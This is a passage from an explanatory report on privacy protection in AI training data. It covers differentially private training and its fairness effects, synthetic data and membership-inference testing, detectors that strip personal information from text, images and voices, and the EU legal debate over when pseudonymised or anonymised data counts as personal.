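| MNIST (handwritten digits) | The digits 2 and 8, with about 90% of the 8s removed | Yes |

In the two exceptions, private training still widened the gap on measures of performance other than accuracy. This happened on several measures for people with difficulty seeing, who are a small minority in the employment data, and on one measure for the bar exam. A developer who checks only accuracy could miss these wider gaps.

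Some researchers had suggested that the harm comes from reusing settings chosen for ordinary training, and that better settings would remove it. Demelius and colleagues found that tuning the settings for private training made the models more accurate on all six datasets. It narrowed the accuracy gap on three, but reduced it to the ordinary model's level only on Compas. Trying many settings on the same data also causes some privacy loss, which developers often leave out of their epsilon.

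Group size isn't the only cause. Demelius and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger group lost more accuracy because its data was more complex and so produced longer gradients. Very strong privacy can narrow the gap between groups, but only because the model gets closer to guessing for everyone. The evidence suggests that small groups often lose more, but a developer has to measure the effect in each case. This requires group labels, and Article 4a of the AI Act restricts their collection.

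Small groups may also get less protection. Epsilon sets the same limit on privacy loss for everybody, but attacks can succeed more often against some groups than others. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) measured these differences in privately trained models and proposed a modified training method. The method did not increase the risk for the better-protected groups in over 90% of cases, but it made the models slightly less accurate.

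### Synthetic data

A synthetic dataset consists of invented records. Software called a generator learns patterns from a real table and produces new rows with similar patterns. The data can still harm someone's privacy, even though none of the rows belongs to a real person.

The agency's table shows how synthetic data can disclose a real person's record even when the software copies no rows. A simple generator might record how often each pair of values occurs together, such as a gender label with a birth year or with a health note. Applicant 9 is the only non-binary applicant in the table, so every non-binary applicant the software generates will share applicant 9's birth year (1985), postcode (1011) and lack of a health condition.

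Companies often check synthetic data for privacy by measuring the distance from each synthetic row to the closest real one. The data passes if the synthetic rows are no closer to the real records used for training than to other real records. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) explains that an exact match between a synthetic row and a real one may be a coincidence, since different people can share the same values, and that the lack of a match doesn't establish privacy.

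Membership tests are more demanding. The tester tries to tell from the synthetic data whether a particular real record was used to train the generator. One way is to train many generators, half with the record and half without, and look for differences in their output. Success can itself be harmful if a person's presence in the training data is sensitive. It also shows that information about that person has passed into the synthetic data, from which an attacker might extract more.

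*The DCR Delusion* (2025) compared distance tests with membership tests on more than 10,000 synthetic datasets. Most of the datasets passed the distance tests that companies use. But membership tests aimed at unusual records reached an AUC above 0.8 for highly vulnerable records, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and worked equally well whether a dataset had passed or failed the distance test. This result applies to outliers, so an ordinary applicant may be much safer, but a publisher can't use the distance test to identify the people who are exposed.

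Passing one membership inference test doesn't prove that synthetic data is safe. In *Ensembling Membership Inference Attacks Against Tabular Generative Models*, Ward and Wang (2025) ran what they describe as the largest comparison of such attacks on synthetic data. They found that no single attack was always the best and that combining several was more reliable than choosing one. Attacks also improve over time. *Finding Connections* (2026) notes that existing methods fail to exploit the links between tables, such as a list of customers and a list of their purchases. The links may be safe, or the right attack may not have been found yet.

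Synthetic data can still be a good choice. *ReMIA* (2026) tested several generators and found that, on some measures, synthetic data balanced privacy and realism better than the traditional method of adding noise to real records.

The publisher can train the generator with differential privacy, which gives a guarantee that does not depend on which attacks have been tried. The same epsilon then covers everything the generator produces, however many rows the publisher draws. *Aim High, Stay Private* (2025) did this with health data from wearable devices and surveys. At its setting of ε = 10, an attacker could in theory go from 50% to 99.995% certainty. In practice, a simple membership attack on eight people whose original records were easy to identify did little better than guessing. This is encouraging, but it was only one simple attack on very few people.

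A membership test that finds no leakage is more convincing if the tester has shown that it can detect leakage. *CoRTeC* (2026), a study of differentially private synthetic tables, checked this for four attacks by presenting 900 real training rows as synthetic. Three of the four attacks detected the leakage on both datasets. The paper still cautions that such attacks "bound leakage only as far as they are strong".

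Differential privacy would also prevent the generator from revealing applicant 9. With ε = 1, noise of up to 3 would hide a count of one, so the synthetic table might contain no non-binary applicants or several with random details. But a developer could then no longer use the table to find out how a hiring program treats non-binary people.

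## Removing personal information from text, images and speech

The recruitment agency could group its applicants' birth years because it knew which column held them. A doctor's note, a photograph or a recorded phone call has no columns, so an identifying detail can be anywhere, such as in a remark about a neighbour's dog or on a poster in the background. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that "secrets have no borders". Whether a sentence identifies someone depends on its context and on what the reader already knows, and software that searches for certain kinds of word cannot assess either.

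### One paragraph, three replacements

Suppose that Marta Lindqvist has been to a clinic, and a developer wants to train a model on the doctor's note:

> Marta Lindqvist came in on 3 March with chest pain. Her phone number is 070-174 06 05 and her e-mail is marta@example.org. She is a nurse at the children's hospital in Umeå and treasurer of the union branch there. The pain began the night after she pulled two boys out of the river. The rescue was on the evening news.

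Software usually cleans such a text in three steps:

1. **Pattern matching.** A regular expression is a formula for the shape of a piece of text. The one in *SantaCoder* (2023), a report on a model that writes program code, looks for characters without spaces, an @ sign, more characters, a full stop and an ending. It would find Lindqvist's e-mail address. A pattern for American phone numbers would miss her Swedish one, because the digits are grouped differently.
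2. **Trained detectors.** People mark the names, places and dates in many example texts, and a model learns to predict which words belong to one. It uses the surrounding words, so it can tell May the month from May the person. Here it would probably find "Marta Lindqvist", "3 March" and "Umeå".
3. **Replacement.** The software deletes what it has found, puts a placeholder there, or inserts a realistic substitute.

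| Replacement | Start of the note |
|---|---|
| Deletion | came in on with chest pain. Her number is and her e-mail is . She is a nurse at the children's hospital in |
| Placeholders | [NAME] came in on [DATE] with chest pain. Her number is [PHONE] and her e-mail is [E-MAIL]. She is a nurse at the children's hospital in [PLACE] |
| Substitutes | Karin Holm came in on 9 May with chest pain. Her number is 070-174 06 88 and her e-mail is karin@example.com. She is a nurse at the children's hospital in Lund |

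Deleting personal information leaves broken sentences in a language model's training data. Replacing it with placeholders keeps the grammar intact, but any real name that the detector missed stands out among them. Replacing it with realistic substitutes hides missed names, because readers can't tell which names are invented. However, the text then contains false statements, and an invented name such as Karin Holm may belong to a real person.

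All three versions keep the last sentence, so anyone who searches the news for a nurse who saved two boys from a river will find Lindqvist's name and know that she had chest pain. Her job and union post might be enough to identify her even without the rescue. The EDPB accordingly describes replacing direct identifiers with placeholders as a form of pseudonymisation.

### What the makers of open corpora remove

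The makers of the largest text collections do much less than this. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text whose makers anonymised only e-mail addresses and public IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. FineWeb-2, which covers more than 1,000 languages, is anonymised in the same way. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a model trained partly on FineWeb-2, warns that names and phone numbers may remain, and mentions a form for requesting their removal. If the clinic's note were on the web, FineWeb's filter would remove only Lindqvist's e-mail address.

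*Dolma* (2024) describes a filter that also covers phone numbers. If a page had up to five matches, the makers replaced them with placeholders. They dropped pages with six or more, on the theory that a page full of contact details probably contains other personal information too. The two rules affected 0.02% and 0.001% of the documents from Common Crawl. One page in 5,000 seems very few, given how many web pages list contact details, so the patterns may have missed a lot. (Dolma 3, the collection behind *Olmo 3*, has since succeeded this version.)

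Developers rely on patterns because trained detectors are slow. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, consider Presidio, Microsoft's detector, slightly more accurate but far too slow for hundreds of billions of words. They improved the patterns from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which Dolma's makers had used, and ran them on the Pile, a public collection of 383 billion tokens. They then checked a sample of the matches by hand:

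| Type | Matches in the Pile | Estimated real ones | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mail addresses | 16.4 million | 12.6 million | 77% |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 4.4 million | 57% |
| US phone numbers | 1.3 million | 0.28 million | 22% |

The older patterns had almost zero precision for phone numbers. One typical false match is 2147483647, the largest whole number that many programs can store, which begins with 214, the area code for Dallas. Subramani and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of real items that the patterns find, because people would have had to read whole documents, exposing the information that the filter is meant to protect.

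Makers of code datasets have gone further, partly because programmers often leave passwords and access keys in their files. SantaCoder's patterns had precision and recall above 90% for e-mail addresses, but found only about half of the keys. For *StarCoder* (2023), the BigCode project trained a detector, StarPII, on files that people had labelled. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was above 90% for names, e-mail addresses and IP addresses, but 73% for passwords.

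For the next version, described in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), BigCode used StarPII to remove six kinds of personal detail from code and programmers' discussions, but only e-mail addresses from scientific papers. It gave participants in the discussions numbered names so that readers could still follow who answered whom, but left in mentions of people who had not taken part.

The newest version, The Stack v3, comes in two forms. Its makers ran StarPII on the training form. According to *stack-v3-full*, the complete form contains the files as they were on GitHub, possibly with credentials, and users are responsible for redacting them. Anyone can therefore find an address deleted from the training form by looking up the same file in the complete form. Web text has a similar weakness, because searching for an unchanged sentence often leads to the original page.

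### What a 98% recall leaves behind

Suppose that a collection contains 100 million e-mail addresses and the filter finds 98% of them, leaving two million in the data. If the filter's precision is 77%, it deletes about 127 million pieces of text in total, and about 29 million of those are not e-mail addresses.

If a person's address occurs more than once, the chance that a filter protects them is lower than 98%. For an address on ten pages, the filter has a 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, chance of finding every copy if its errors are independent. Errors are often not independent, because a filter that can't handle an unusual format will miss an address written that way on all ten pages. A small number of people may therefore account for most of the two million.

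E-mail addresses left in training data can reappear in a model's output. Subramani and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters up to 80 tokens of the text that preceded each address in its training data. The model reproduced about 20% of the addresses exactly.

### Detectors in 2026

OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter in April, a detector small enough to run on a laptop. It labels every token in one pass as part of one of eight kinds of item, such as a private person's name or a password, or as none of them. Its results depend heavily on the text. In the table, SPY is a set of invented questions to doctors and lawyers:

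| Test | Tester | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text in six languages | OpenAI | 94.0% | 98.0% |
| SPY | OpenAI | 41.4% | 79.5% |
| SPY, after further training on a tenth of its training examples | OpenAI | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| SPY, medical questions only | Uppala | 32.4% | 81.8% |

The fourth result is from *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), an independent test on 32 datasets. Uppala counted only items with exactly the right boundaries, whereas OpenAI counted tokens. The low precision is partly an artefact, because SPY labels only details about the person asking, so marking the name of that person's sister counts as an error.

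The low recall is harder to dismiss. A company that relies on the reported 98% and runs the filter on its patients' letters could miss a fifth of the personal details. Further training solves most of the problem, but someone must first label examples from the company's own texts.

Privacy Filter also relies on surrounding words. It found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before them, 57% when the phrase came after, and 32% when the numbers stood alone.

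Competing tools have similar limits. The detector in *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) has a recall of 72% on legal texts and 68% on medical texts. The older general-purpose model GPT-4o reached 95% on SPY's medical questions in Uppala's test, but would cost far more to run on a large corpus. *REDACT* (2026) tested the detection of 51 kinds of personal detail in 25 languages, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an F1 score of only 0.636. Rule-based detection did worst on the most sensitive details and on details that were paraphrased rather than stated outright. OpenAI warns against treating its own filter as a guarantee of anonymisation.

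### Measuring what a reader can still find out

A detector's recall does not show whether a reader can still identify someone. For *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, Pilán, Øvrelid and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark what would have to be hidden in 1,268 European Court of Human Rights judgments to conceal the identity of one person in each, usually the applicant. *Neural Text Sanitization with Privacy Risk Indicators* (2023) reports that only 4.4% of the words the annotators labelled were direct identifiers, while 63% were quasi-identifiers.

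The benchmark counts a detail as hidden only if the software has masked every mention of it. If a name appears 12 times and the software masks 11, it has failed. Recall for direct identifiers gets its own score, since a single one can reveal who the person is:

| Software | Direct identifiers hidden | Quasi-identifiers hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 46% | 76% | 76% |
| General name detector | 94% | 87% | 44% |
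| Model trained on the benchmark | 100% | 92% | 84% |

Presidio's recall was 71% by the usual method of counting, but that figure hid its worst failure. It had never learned to recognise case numbers, which anyone can use to look up an applicant. The general detector masked them only because it masked most long numbers. Even the third model would probably do worse on texts unlike court judgments. The benchmark also compares software with the annotators' opinions about what to mask, and no one tried to identify the applicants from the masked texts.

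Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, simulated an attacker. They used patient descriptions from US medical exam questions and proceeded as follows:

1. A language model splits each description into single facts, and the attacker gets three of them, reworded.
2. A search program looks for the cleaned description that best fits those three facts.
3. A language model judges how much of the original description the attacker can read in the one the program found.

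| Treatment | Attacker finds the right description | Information left | Exam questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure detector | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Repeated rewriting by a language model | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Differentially private synthetic text (ε = 1024) | – | 10% | 42% |

The 74% for Azure's tool has drawn the most attention, but it is not the share of patients the attacker identified. Even unedited descriptions score only 85%, and much of what the tool leaves in is symptoms, which it is not supposed to remove. The 79% is more worrying, because someone who knows three facts about a patient could usually find the right record and read the rest.

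The synthetic patient descriptions were nearly useless. A model answered 42% of the exam questions correctly with them and 44% with no description at all. The descriptions also had practically no theoretical privacy guarantee, because they were generated with an epsilon of 1024.

### Rewriting by language models

The repeated rewriting in that comparison comes from *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024). One model reads a text and guesses the writer's age, sex, location and five other attributes, explaining which words led to each guess. A second model changes those words, and the first guesses again. Applied to the clinic's note, this process might produce "A health worker came in with chest pain that began the night after heavy physical effort." This version leaves out the rescue, but it also loses the information that cold water or shock may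 have contributed to the pain.

Staab and colleagues tested the method on the comments of 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 guessed 87% of the attributes correctly from the original comments, 66% after Azure's detector had masked them and 42% after five rounds of rewriting. After three rounds, it named the writer's city correctly in only 1.3% of cases, but the country in 46%. Fifty human readers rated the rewritten texts as much more readable than the masked ones (0.89 against 0.38, on a scale up to 1).

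GPT-4 both rewrote the text and judged the result in this test, so a stronger model or an agent with web search might recover more personal information. Some correct guesses relied on stereotypes. For example, GPT-4 guessed "female" from a comment about lipstick after rewriting had removed every statement of the writer's sex.

Cost limits the method to small datasets. Each round cost up to 3.5 cents per Reddit comment. At that price, one round for the 5 billion documents in FineWeb-2 would cost up to $175 million, even if every document were as short as a comment.

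### Photographs and scanned pages

The usual way to protect people in photographs is to detect their faces and blur them by replacing each pixel with an average of its neighbours. This fails when the detector misses a face, as happened in CommonPool. A light blur may also leave enough of a pattern to recognise the person, which a solid box over the face would not. Richard McPherson, Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov showed in 2016 that a network trained on blurred faces could recognise people in other blurred pictures.

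In 2021, Kaiyu Yang and colleagues tested developers' long-held fear that blurring faces would make pictures less useful for training. They used ImageNet, a collection of 1.4 million photographs in 1,000 categories that researchers use to train object-recognition models. Only three of the categories are kinds of people, such as scuba divers, but 17% of the pictures contained a face. The team marked 562,626 faces with Amazon's Rekognition and human checkers, blurred them, and trained the same models on the original and the blurred pictures.

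Blurring faces reduced the models' overall accuracy by no more than about one percentage point. The loss was larger for things that people hold or wear close to the face, such as harmonicas and masks. The result removed the main excuse for leaving strangers' faces in object-recognition data, but it doesn't help developers whose models have to learn about faces.

Dataset creators can replace the faces in images with invented ones. Software cuts out each face, and an image generator fills the gap with a new one that fits the position of the head and the lighting. The picture still looks natural, so developers can use it to train a program that detects faces. But the new face may look older or have a different expression, which would make the original age or expression labels wrong.

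Neither method hides the rest of the picture. In another 2016 study, Seong Joon Oh and colleagues trained software on a few tagged photographs of each person. It recognised people with obscured heads from their bodies, clothes and surroundings far more often than chance. A human viewer can identify someone from a tattoo, a name badge or a house number. The caption of the CommonPool picture of the unconscious child gave the child's name, so even a perfect blur would not have concealed the child's identity.

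Software has to read the text in a scanned document before it can find personal information to remove. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a public collection of 400,000 scanned pages and compared four detectors with human annotators on 1,773 of them. Presidio found 97% of the documents with a US social security number, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft's Azure service 70%. Seven of the eleven kinds of sensitive detail that the annotators recorded were not covered by any detector, and no detector could tell a home address from an employer's. The auditors therefore marked everything by hand, which also gave them each item's position on the page.

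### Voices

A recording can identify its speaker by the sound of the voice as well as by the words. Voice conversion software changes the sound. It separates the recording into speech sounds, pitch and a list of numbers that describes the speaker's voice, then replaces that list with one for an artificial voice and generates the speech again.

The VoicePrivacy Challenge, a research competition that began in 2020, measures how well voice conversion hides a speaker's identity. An attacker's program compares two recordings and decides whether they come from the same person. The organisers adjust the program's threshold for a match until it wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right speaker. The error rate at that point is called the equal error rate, and 50% means that the program is guessing. The attacker knows the conversion method and trains the program on converted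 speech, since a program trained only on ordinary speech would be too easy to fool.

In the 2024 challenge, the equal error rate was about 5% for the original recordings and about 34% after the most protective of the organisers' six sample methods. Competitors also had to keep the speech useful, but the same method raised a speech recogniser's word error rate from under 2% to over 4% and cut the accuracy of a program that distinguishes four emotions from about 70% to 38%. In a later contest for attackers, the best entries reduced the equal error rates of several methods by 25% to 44%, so the original figures had overstated the protection.

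Converting the voice doesn't change the words, so if Lindqvist gives her name on the phone, the converted recording still contains it. To remove the name, the developer also has to transcribe the call, run a text detector on the transcript and cut the matching seconds out of the recording.

### Whose names and whose texts

Detectors protect some people less than others. Courtney Mansfield and colleagues tested three name-masking systems in 2022 and found the highest error rates for names associated with Black people and with Asians and Pacific Islanders. OpenAI warns that its Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions. In a multilingual test, the filter's recall was 93% for Portuguese and 80% for Hausa.

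Uppala measured much larger differences. For personal names in a collection of general texts, Privacy Filter's F1 score was 0.40 in English, 0.05 in Italian, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. The scores are low partly because the filter is meant to ignore public figures, and such texts mention many of them, but that doesn't explain why the English score is so much higher. OpenAI's own test gave a recall of 89% for Russian, which uses nearly the same alphabet as Ukrainian, but the test sentences were synthetic. A developer with Ukrainian data should check a sample by hand before trusting either result.

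Deleting too much also does damage. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) examined chats between pupils and maths tutors that a company had cleaned with Presidio. Of 4,648 messages with redactions, 65% had lost something that was not personal data, in a subject where numbers matter. Presidio had also missed names in 159 messages. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), which compares four ways of cleaning CVs, therefore scores both how much personal data the software finds and how many useful business terms survive.

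Filters that drop whole pages can remove much more text from some groups than from others. The web corpus C4 excludes every page that contains a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Jesse Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that this filter had removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% of those in white-aligned English. It had also removed many harmless pages about gay and lesbian people.

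A privacy filter for sensitive topics could have the same effect as C4's list, which was not designed to protect privacy. The EDPB wants developers who scrape the web to filter out special categories of data before collection. The simplest way is to drop every page that mentions an illness, a religion or a sexual orientation. This would protect some patients and gay people from disclosure, but it would also remove much of what patients and gay people have chosen to publish about their own lives.

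## When data, or a model trained on it, is anonymous in law

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a developer can keep it forever, sell it or train on it without a legal ground, and nobody can demand its deletion. But anonymising personal data is a use of that data, so the controller needs a legal ground for that step, and an Article 9 exception if the data includes special categories. The EDPB presumes that the ground for the earlier use also covers anonymisation if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes.

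### Pseudonymised and anonymous data

Article 4(5) GDPR defines pseudonymisation as processing personal data so that nobody can attribute it to a specific person without additional information. The controller must keep that information separately and protect it. A recruitment agency that replaces its applicants' names with codes and locks away the list of codes has pseudonymised its data. The data is still personal for the agency because it can look up the names.

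Destroying the list does not necessarily make the data anonymous, because the rest of a record may still identify someone. Codes calculated from an identifier, such as hashes, give even weaker protection. Software always computes the same hash from the same phone number, and there are only 10 billion ten-digit numbers, so someone with an ordinary gaming computer can hash them all in seconds or minutes and see which one produces a given code.

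Coded data is harder to classify when the company holding it never had the list linking codes to people. On an absolute reading of "identifiable", data is personal for everyone if anyone can identify the person. On a relative reading, it is personal only for a party that can identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use.

### From *Breyer* to *SRB*

In *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (C-582/14, 2016), usually called *Breyer*, the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether visitors' IP addresses stored by German government websites were personal data for the websites' operator. Breyer's address changed with each connection, and only his internet provider knew which customer had used it at a given time.

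The Court held that data can be personal even if no single party has all the information needed to identify someone. But combining that information must be a means reasonably likely to be used, which it is not if the law prohibits the identification or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour. After a cyberattack, the operator could apparently ask the German authorities to obtain the customer's name from the provider. The address was therefore personal data for the operator, subject to the German court's confirmation. The absolute reading would have given the same result, so supporters of both readings later cited the case.

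Two later judgments dealt with data that passes from one party to another. In *Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel* (C-319/22, November 2023), the Court held that a vehicle's identification number can become personal data when a manufacturer gives it to someone who can link it to the owner, and that it is then indirectly personal data for the manufacturer too. *OC v Commission* (C-479/22 P, March 2024) concerned a press release that described a researcher without naming her. The Court examined whether the release's readers, including investigative journalists, could identify her.

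*European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), or *SRB* (C-413/23 P), concerned comments from people who had lost money when the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, asked former shareholders and creditors whether they should receive compensation. Respondents proved their identity in one online form and commented in another. The SRB gave each comment a random 33-digit code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which had valued the bank. Only the SRB could match the codes to names.

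Its privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte, and five people complained to the EDPS, the supervisor of the EU's own institutions. The EDPS found that the SRB should have told them. A lower EU court annulled that decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone. On appeal, the Court of Justice made two main rulings in September 2025:

- **Pseudonymised data is not personal for everyone in all cases.** The comments were personal data for the SRB. They could be anonymous for Deloitte if it was unable to undo the protective measures or to identify the authors in some other way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information.
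- **The SRB had to tell people about Deloitte anyway.** The duty to name recipients arises when the controller collects the data, and people need the information to decide whether to supply it. At that point the comments were personal data for the SRB, so it didn't matter what Deloitte could do with them later.

The Court therefore did not decide whether Deloitte could identify anyone. It set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back for a decision on the SRB's remaining argument. The case arose under the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that regulation's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

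### The EDPB's draft test

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, on which consultation closed on 30 October 2026, build on *SRB*. Under the draft, data is anonymous if it does not relate to a natural person, or if the person it relates to is neither identified nor identifiable. The same data can be anonymous for one party but not for another.

The EDPB wants controllers to consider everyone who might realistically obtain the data, which can include dishonest employees, journalists and criminals. Several common arguments for calling data anonymous carry little weight:

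| Argument | EDPB's response |
|---|---|
| "The recipient has no reason to identify anyone" | Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification can happen by accident |
| "The contract forbids it" | A contract can only complement technical measures |
| "The law forbids it" | This usually counts, unless there is evidence that the parties concerned do not obey the law or that nobody enforces it |
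| "The recipient lacks the skills" | The recipient could hire someone |

If data is personal for a controller, the EDPB's draft guidelines also treat it as personal for a processor, a company that handles it on the controller's behalf, even if the processor cannot identify anyone from it. The law firm Covington's commentary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), calls this striking because *SRB* itself concerned data shared with a processor. Under the draft, the comments could not have been anonymous for Deloitte if it was only a processor.

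Controllers can apply the test in two ways. Under the contextual approach, they assess what each party could do with the data. This follows the legal standard exactly, but a controller that overlooks what one party could do may wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, they ignore the differences between parties and ask whether identification is possible at all. They may then treat anonymous data as personal, which is the safer mistake. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and using the contextual one for any weakness it reveals.

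Both approaches use three criteria:

- **No Record Isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to one individual.
- **No Linkage:** nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in another dataset. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a board-game shop that removes names from its sales records. The data fails if the purchases match the collections that customers list on a public website.
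- **No Inference:** nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights and interests and must depend on the data, so that general knowledge would not have been enough.

A bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain characteristics often default, and apply this to a new customer. The inference concerns the customer but does not rely on the customer's data, so the old records can still be anonymous. When it is unclear where an inference came from, the EDPB suggests producing the data twice, once with the person's records and once without, which is the same comparison that differential privacy is based on. If the inference works equally well both times, it doesn't depend on that person's records.

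Data that meets all three criteria can be presumed anonymous. If it fails any of them, the controller has to investigate further. For instance, in a cinema survey with 30 free-text questions, nearly every set of answers will be unique, but the data can still be anonymous if nothing connects the answers to a person. When records can be linked to another dataset, the controller must test the combined data again. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, welcomes this two-stage design because it keeps the criteria from becoming a crude checklist.

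### Testing the nine applicants

The agency's table of nine invented job applicants shows how demanding the criteria are. After the agency had grouped birth years in pairs and shortened the postcodes, it could either keep the gender column or drop it:

| Criterion | Gender column kept | Gender column dropped |
|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | Fails: seven of nine records are unique | Fails: four of nine records are unique |
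| No Linkage | Probably fails for the non-binary applicant | Probably met: each applicant shares birth years and postcode with at least three others |
| No Inference | Fails: both men born in 1986–87 have depression | Uncertain: half of those born in 1986–87 have depression |

The EDPB's criterion covers all values, including the health note, so more records are unique under it than under *k*-anonymity. But this kind of uniqueness is often harmless. Without the gender column, only someone who already knows that applicant 1 has diabetes can find her row, and they would learn nothing new from it. If the agency added a column showing who had been rejected, they would also learn whether she was.

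The inference about depression is a more serious problem. In the version without gender, anyone who knows that a person born in 1987 applied can infer a 50% chance that the person has depression, compared with 22% for the whole table. The EDPB gives no percentage, but it requires an inference to be reliable enough for someone to treat the person differently, and a prejudiced employer might well do so on a 50% chance.

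Under the contextual approach, this version may still count as anonymous for a developer that has never met the applicants and cannot find out who applied. The EDPB reasons similarly about a research institute with a well-protected table of patients. People who know that a particular patient is in the table could infer the diagnosis, but they are extremely unlikely to see the table, and the institute's own staff do not know who is in it.

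The developer would lose this advantage if it trained a program under the agency's instructions, because it would then be a processor and the agency can identify all nine applicants. The developer would also lose the advantage if the agency published the table, because the applicants' colleagues could then read it.

### Mixed datasets, and how anonymity ends

A technique may protect most people in a dataset but not all. In the version with the gender column, the non-binary applicant is easier to identify than the others. The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If it isn't, the controller must treat the entire dataset as containing personal data unless it handles the records that don't meet this standard separately from the rest. *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), from another law firm, Sidley,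 summarises the rule more leniently as a record-by-record assessment, which is accurate only for controllers that separate the records.

Anonymity can also end without any change to the data. Identification techniques improve, other datasets leak, and people publish more about themselves. Once the likelihood of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again, and whoever processes it is responsible under the GDPR. For the AOL search histories, this took 20 years. A security breach can have the same effect immediately if it exposes the information that the controller had kept separate.

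The EDPB therefore recommends safety margins and regular reassessment. A publisher can reassess a public training dataset but cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so the first decision to call the data anonymous is often final in practice.

### The 2014 opinion and the US health-data rule

The EDPB's draft would replace a 2014 opinion by its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party. The opinion used similar criteria (singling out, linkability and inference) but came close to the absolute reading. If a controller kept its original records and passed on a detailed copy without names, the opinion treated the copy as personal data for everyone. Many lawyers concluded that data was anonymous only after the controller had aggregated it and destroyed the originals. Under the 2026 draft, an agency can keep its records and still give a developer a version that is anonymous for the developer.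 Controllers that assessed their data under the 2014 opinion do not have to redo those assessments, though the EDPB encourages them to check the data periodically.

The United States has a much more mechanical rule for health data. Under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US law on health records, a hospital or insurer can de-identify data in either of two ways. It can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, or it can remove 18 kinds of identifier relating to patients and their relatives, employers and household members. The list includes:

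- names, phone numbers, e-mail addresses and social security numbers
- all parts of a date except the year, and exact ages over 89
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code area with more than 20,000 people
- full-face photographs, fingerprints and voiceprints
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

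A list like this is easy to apply and check. But it allows the table to include the birth year, gender and shortened postcode of the nine applicants, and each of them has a different combination of these, even without the grouping. The table could therefore meet the US rule and fail all three of the EDPB's criteria. The same details would be far less revealing in a national dataset, because many people would share them, but the list is the same whatever the size of the dataset and whoever receives it.

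Free text exposes a different weakness. Somebody has to notice that the river rescue in Marta Lindqvist's clinic note is a "unique identifying characteristic".

### The Council's Article 25a

The European Commission proposed in the data omnibus to write the relative reading into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under one clause, data would not become personal for a holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. According to PPC Land, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that this went beyond *SRB* and contradicted the Court's finding that data can become personal when its holder makes it available to someone who can identify people.

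Member states took a different approach. An early Council of the EU paper included an Article 29a, which would move existing explanations from the GDPR's preamble into the law itself and have the EDPB issue an opinion. In September 2026, a new compromise left the general definition unchanged but added a rule on pseudonymised data, according to *EU governments revise GDPR pseudonymized data rules in new digital package compromise* (Tar, 2026).

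The Council's October position places this rule in a new Article 25a. As Cornelißen describes it, pseudonymised data is not personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it. If the third party passes the data to someone who can identify them, the third party is again processing personal data. Companies that process data on a controller's behalf are always subject to the GDPR. The EDPB would have to explain what pseudonymisation and anonymisation require in practice.

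This is close to the EDPB's draft, but without the clause the authorities had objected to. The rule on passing data to others may matter most to a developer that buys pseudonymised training data. If the developer releases the dataset publicly, some readers will probably be able to identify people the developer could not.

### For and against the relative reading

In *SRB*, the Court defended the relative reading on practical grounds, because the law cannot impose duties that require knowing who people are, such as informing them, on a company that has no way of finding out. The absolute reading would also make the word "identifiable" nearly redundant, since almost any data about people is identifiable to somebody, at least to whoever collected it.

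*Context Is Not a Loophole*, a commentary on the 2026 draft, also argues that if careful anonymisation does not free a company from the GDPR, the company may stop anonymising data and keep using fully personal data under more complicated arrangements, which does not help the people concerned.

The EDPS rejected this reading in *SRB*, arguing in its oral pleading that the comments would be personal data even if Deloitte had proved that it could not obtain the SRB's list (EDPS, 2025). It also argued that lawmakers had distinguished pseudonymised data from anonymous data because information identifying the person still exists alongside a pseudonymised record. The EDPB, which supported the EDPS in court, warned that this reading would let companies share pseudonymised data, publish it or send it abroad without restriction.

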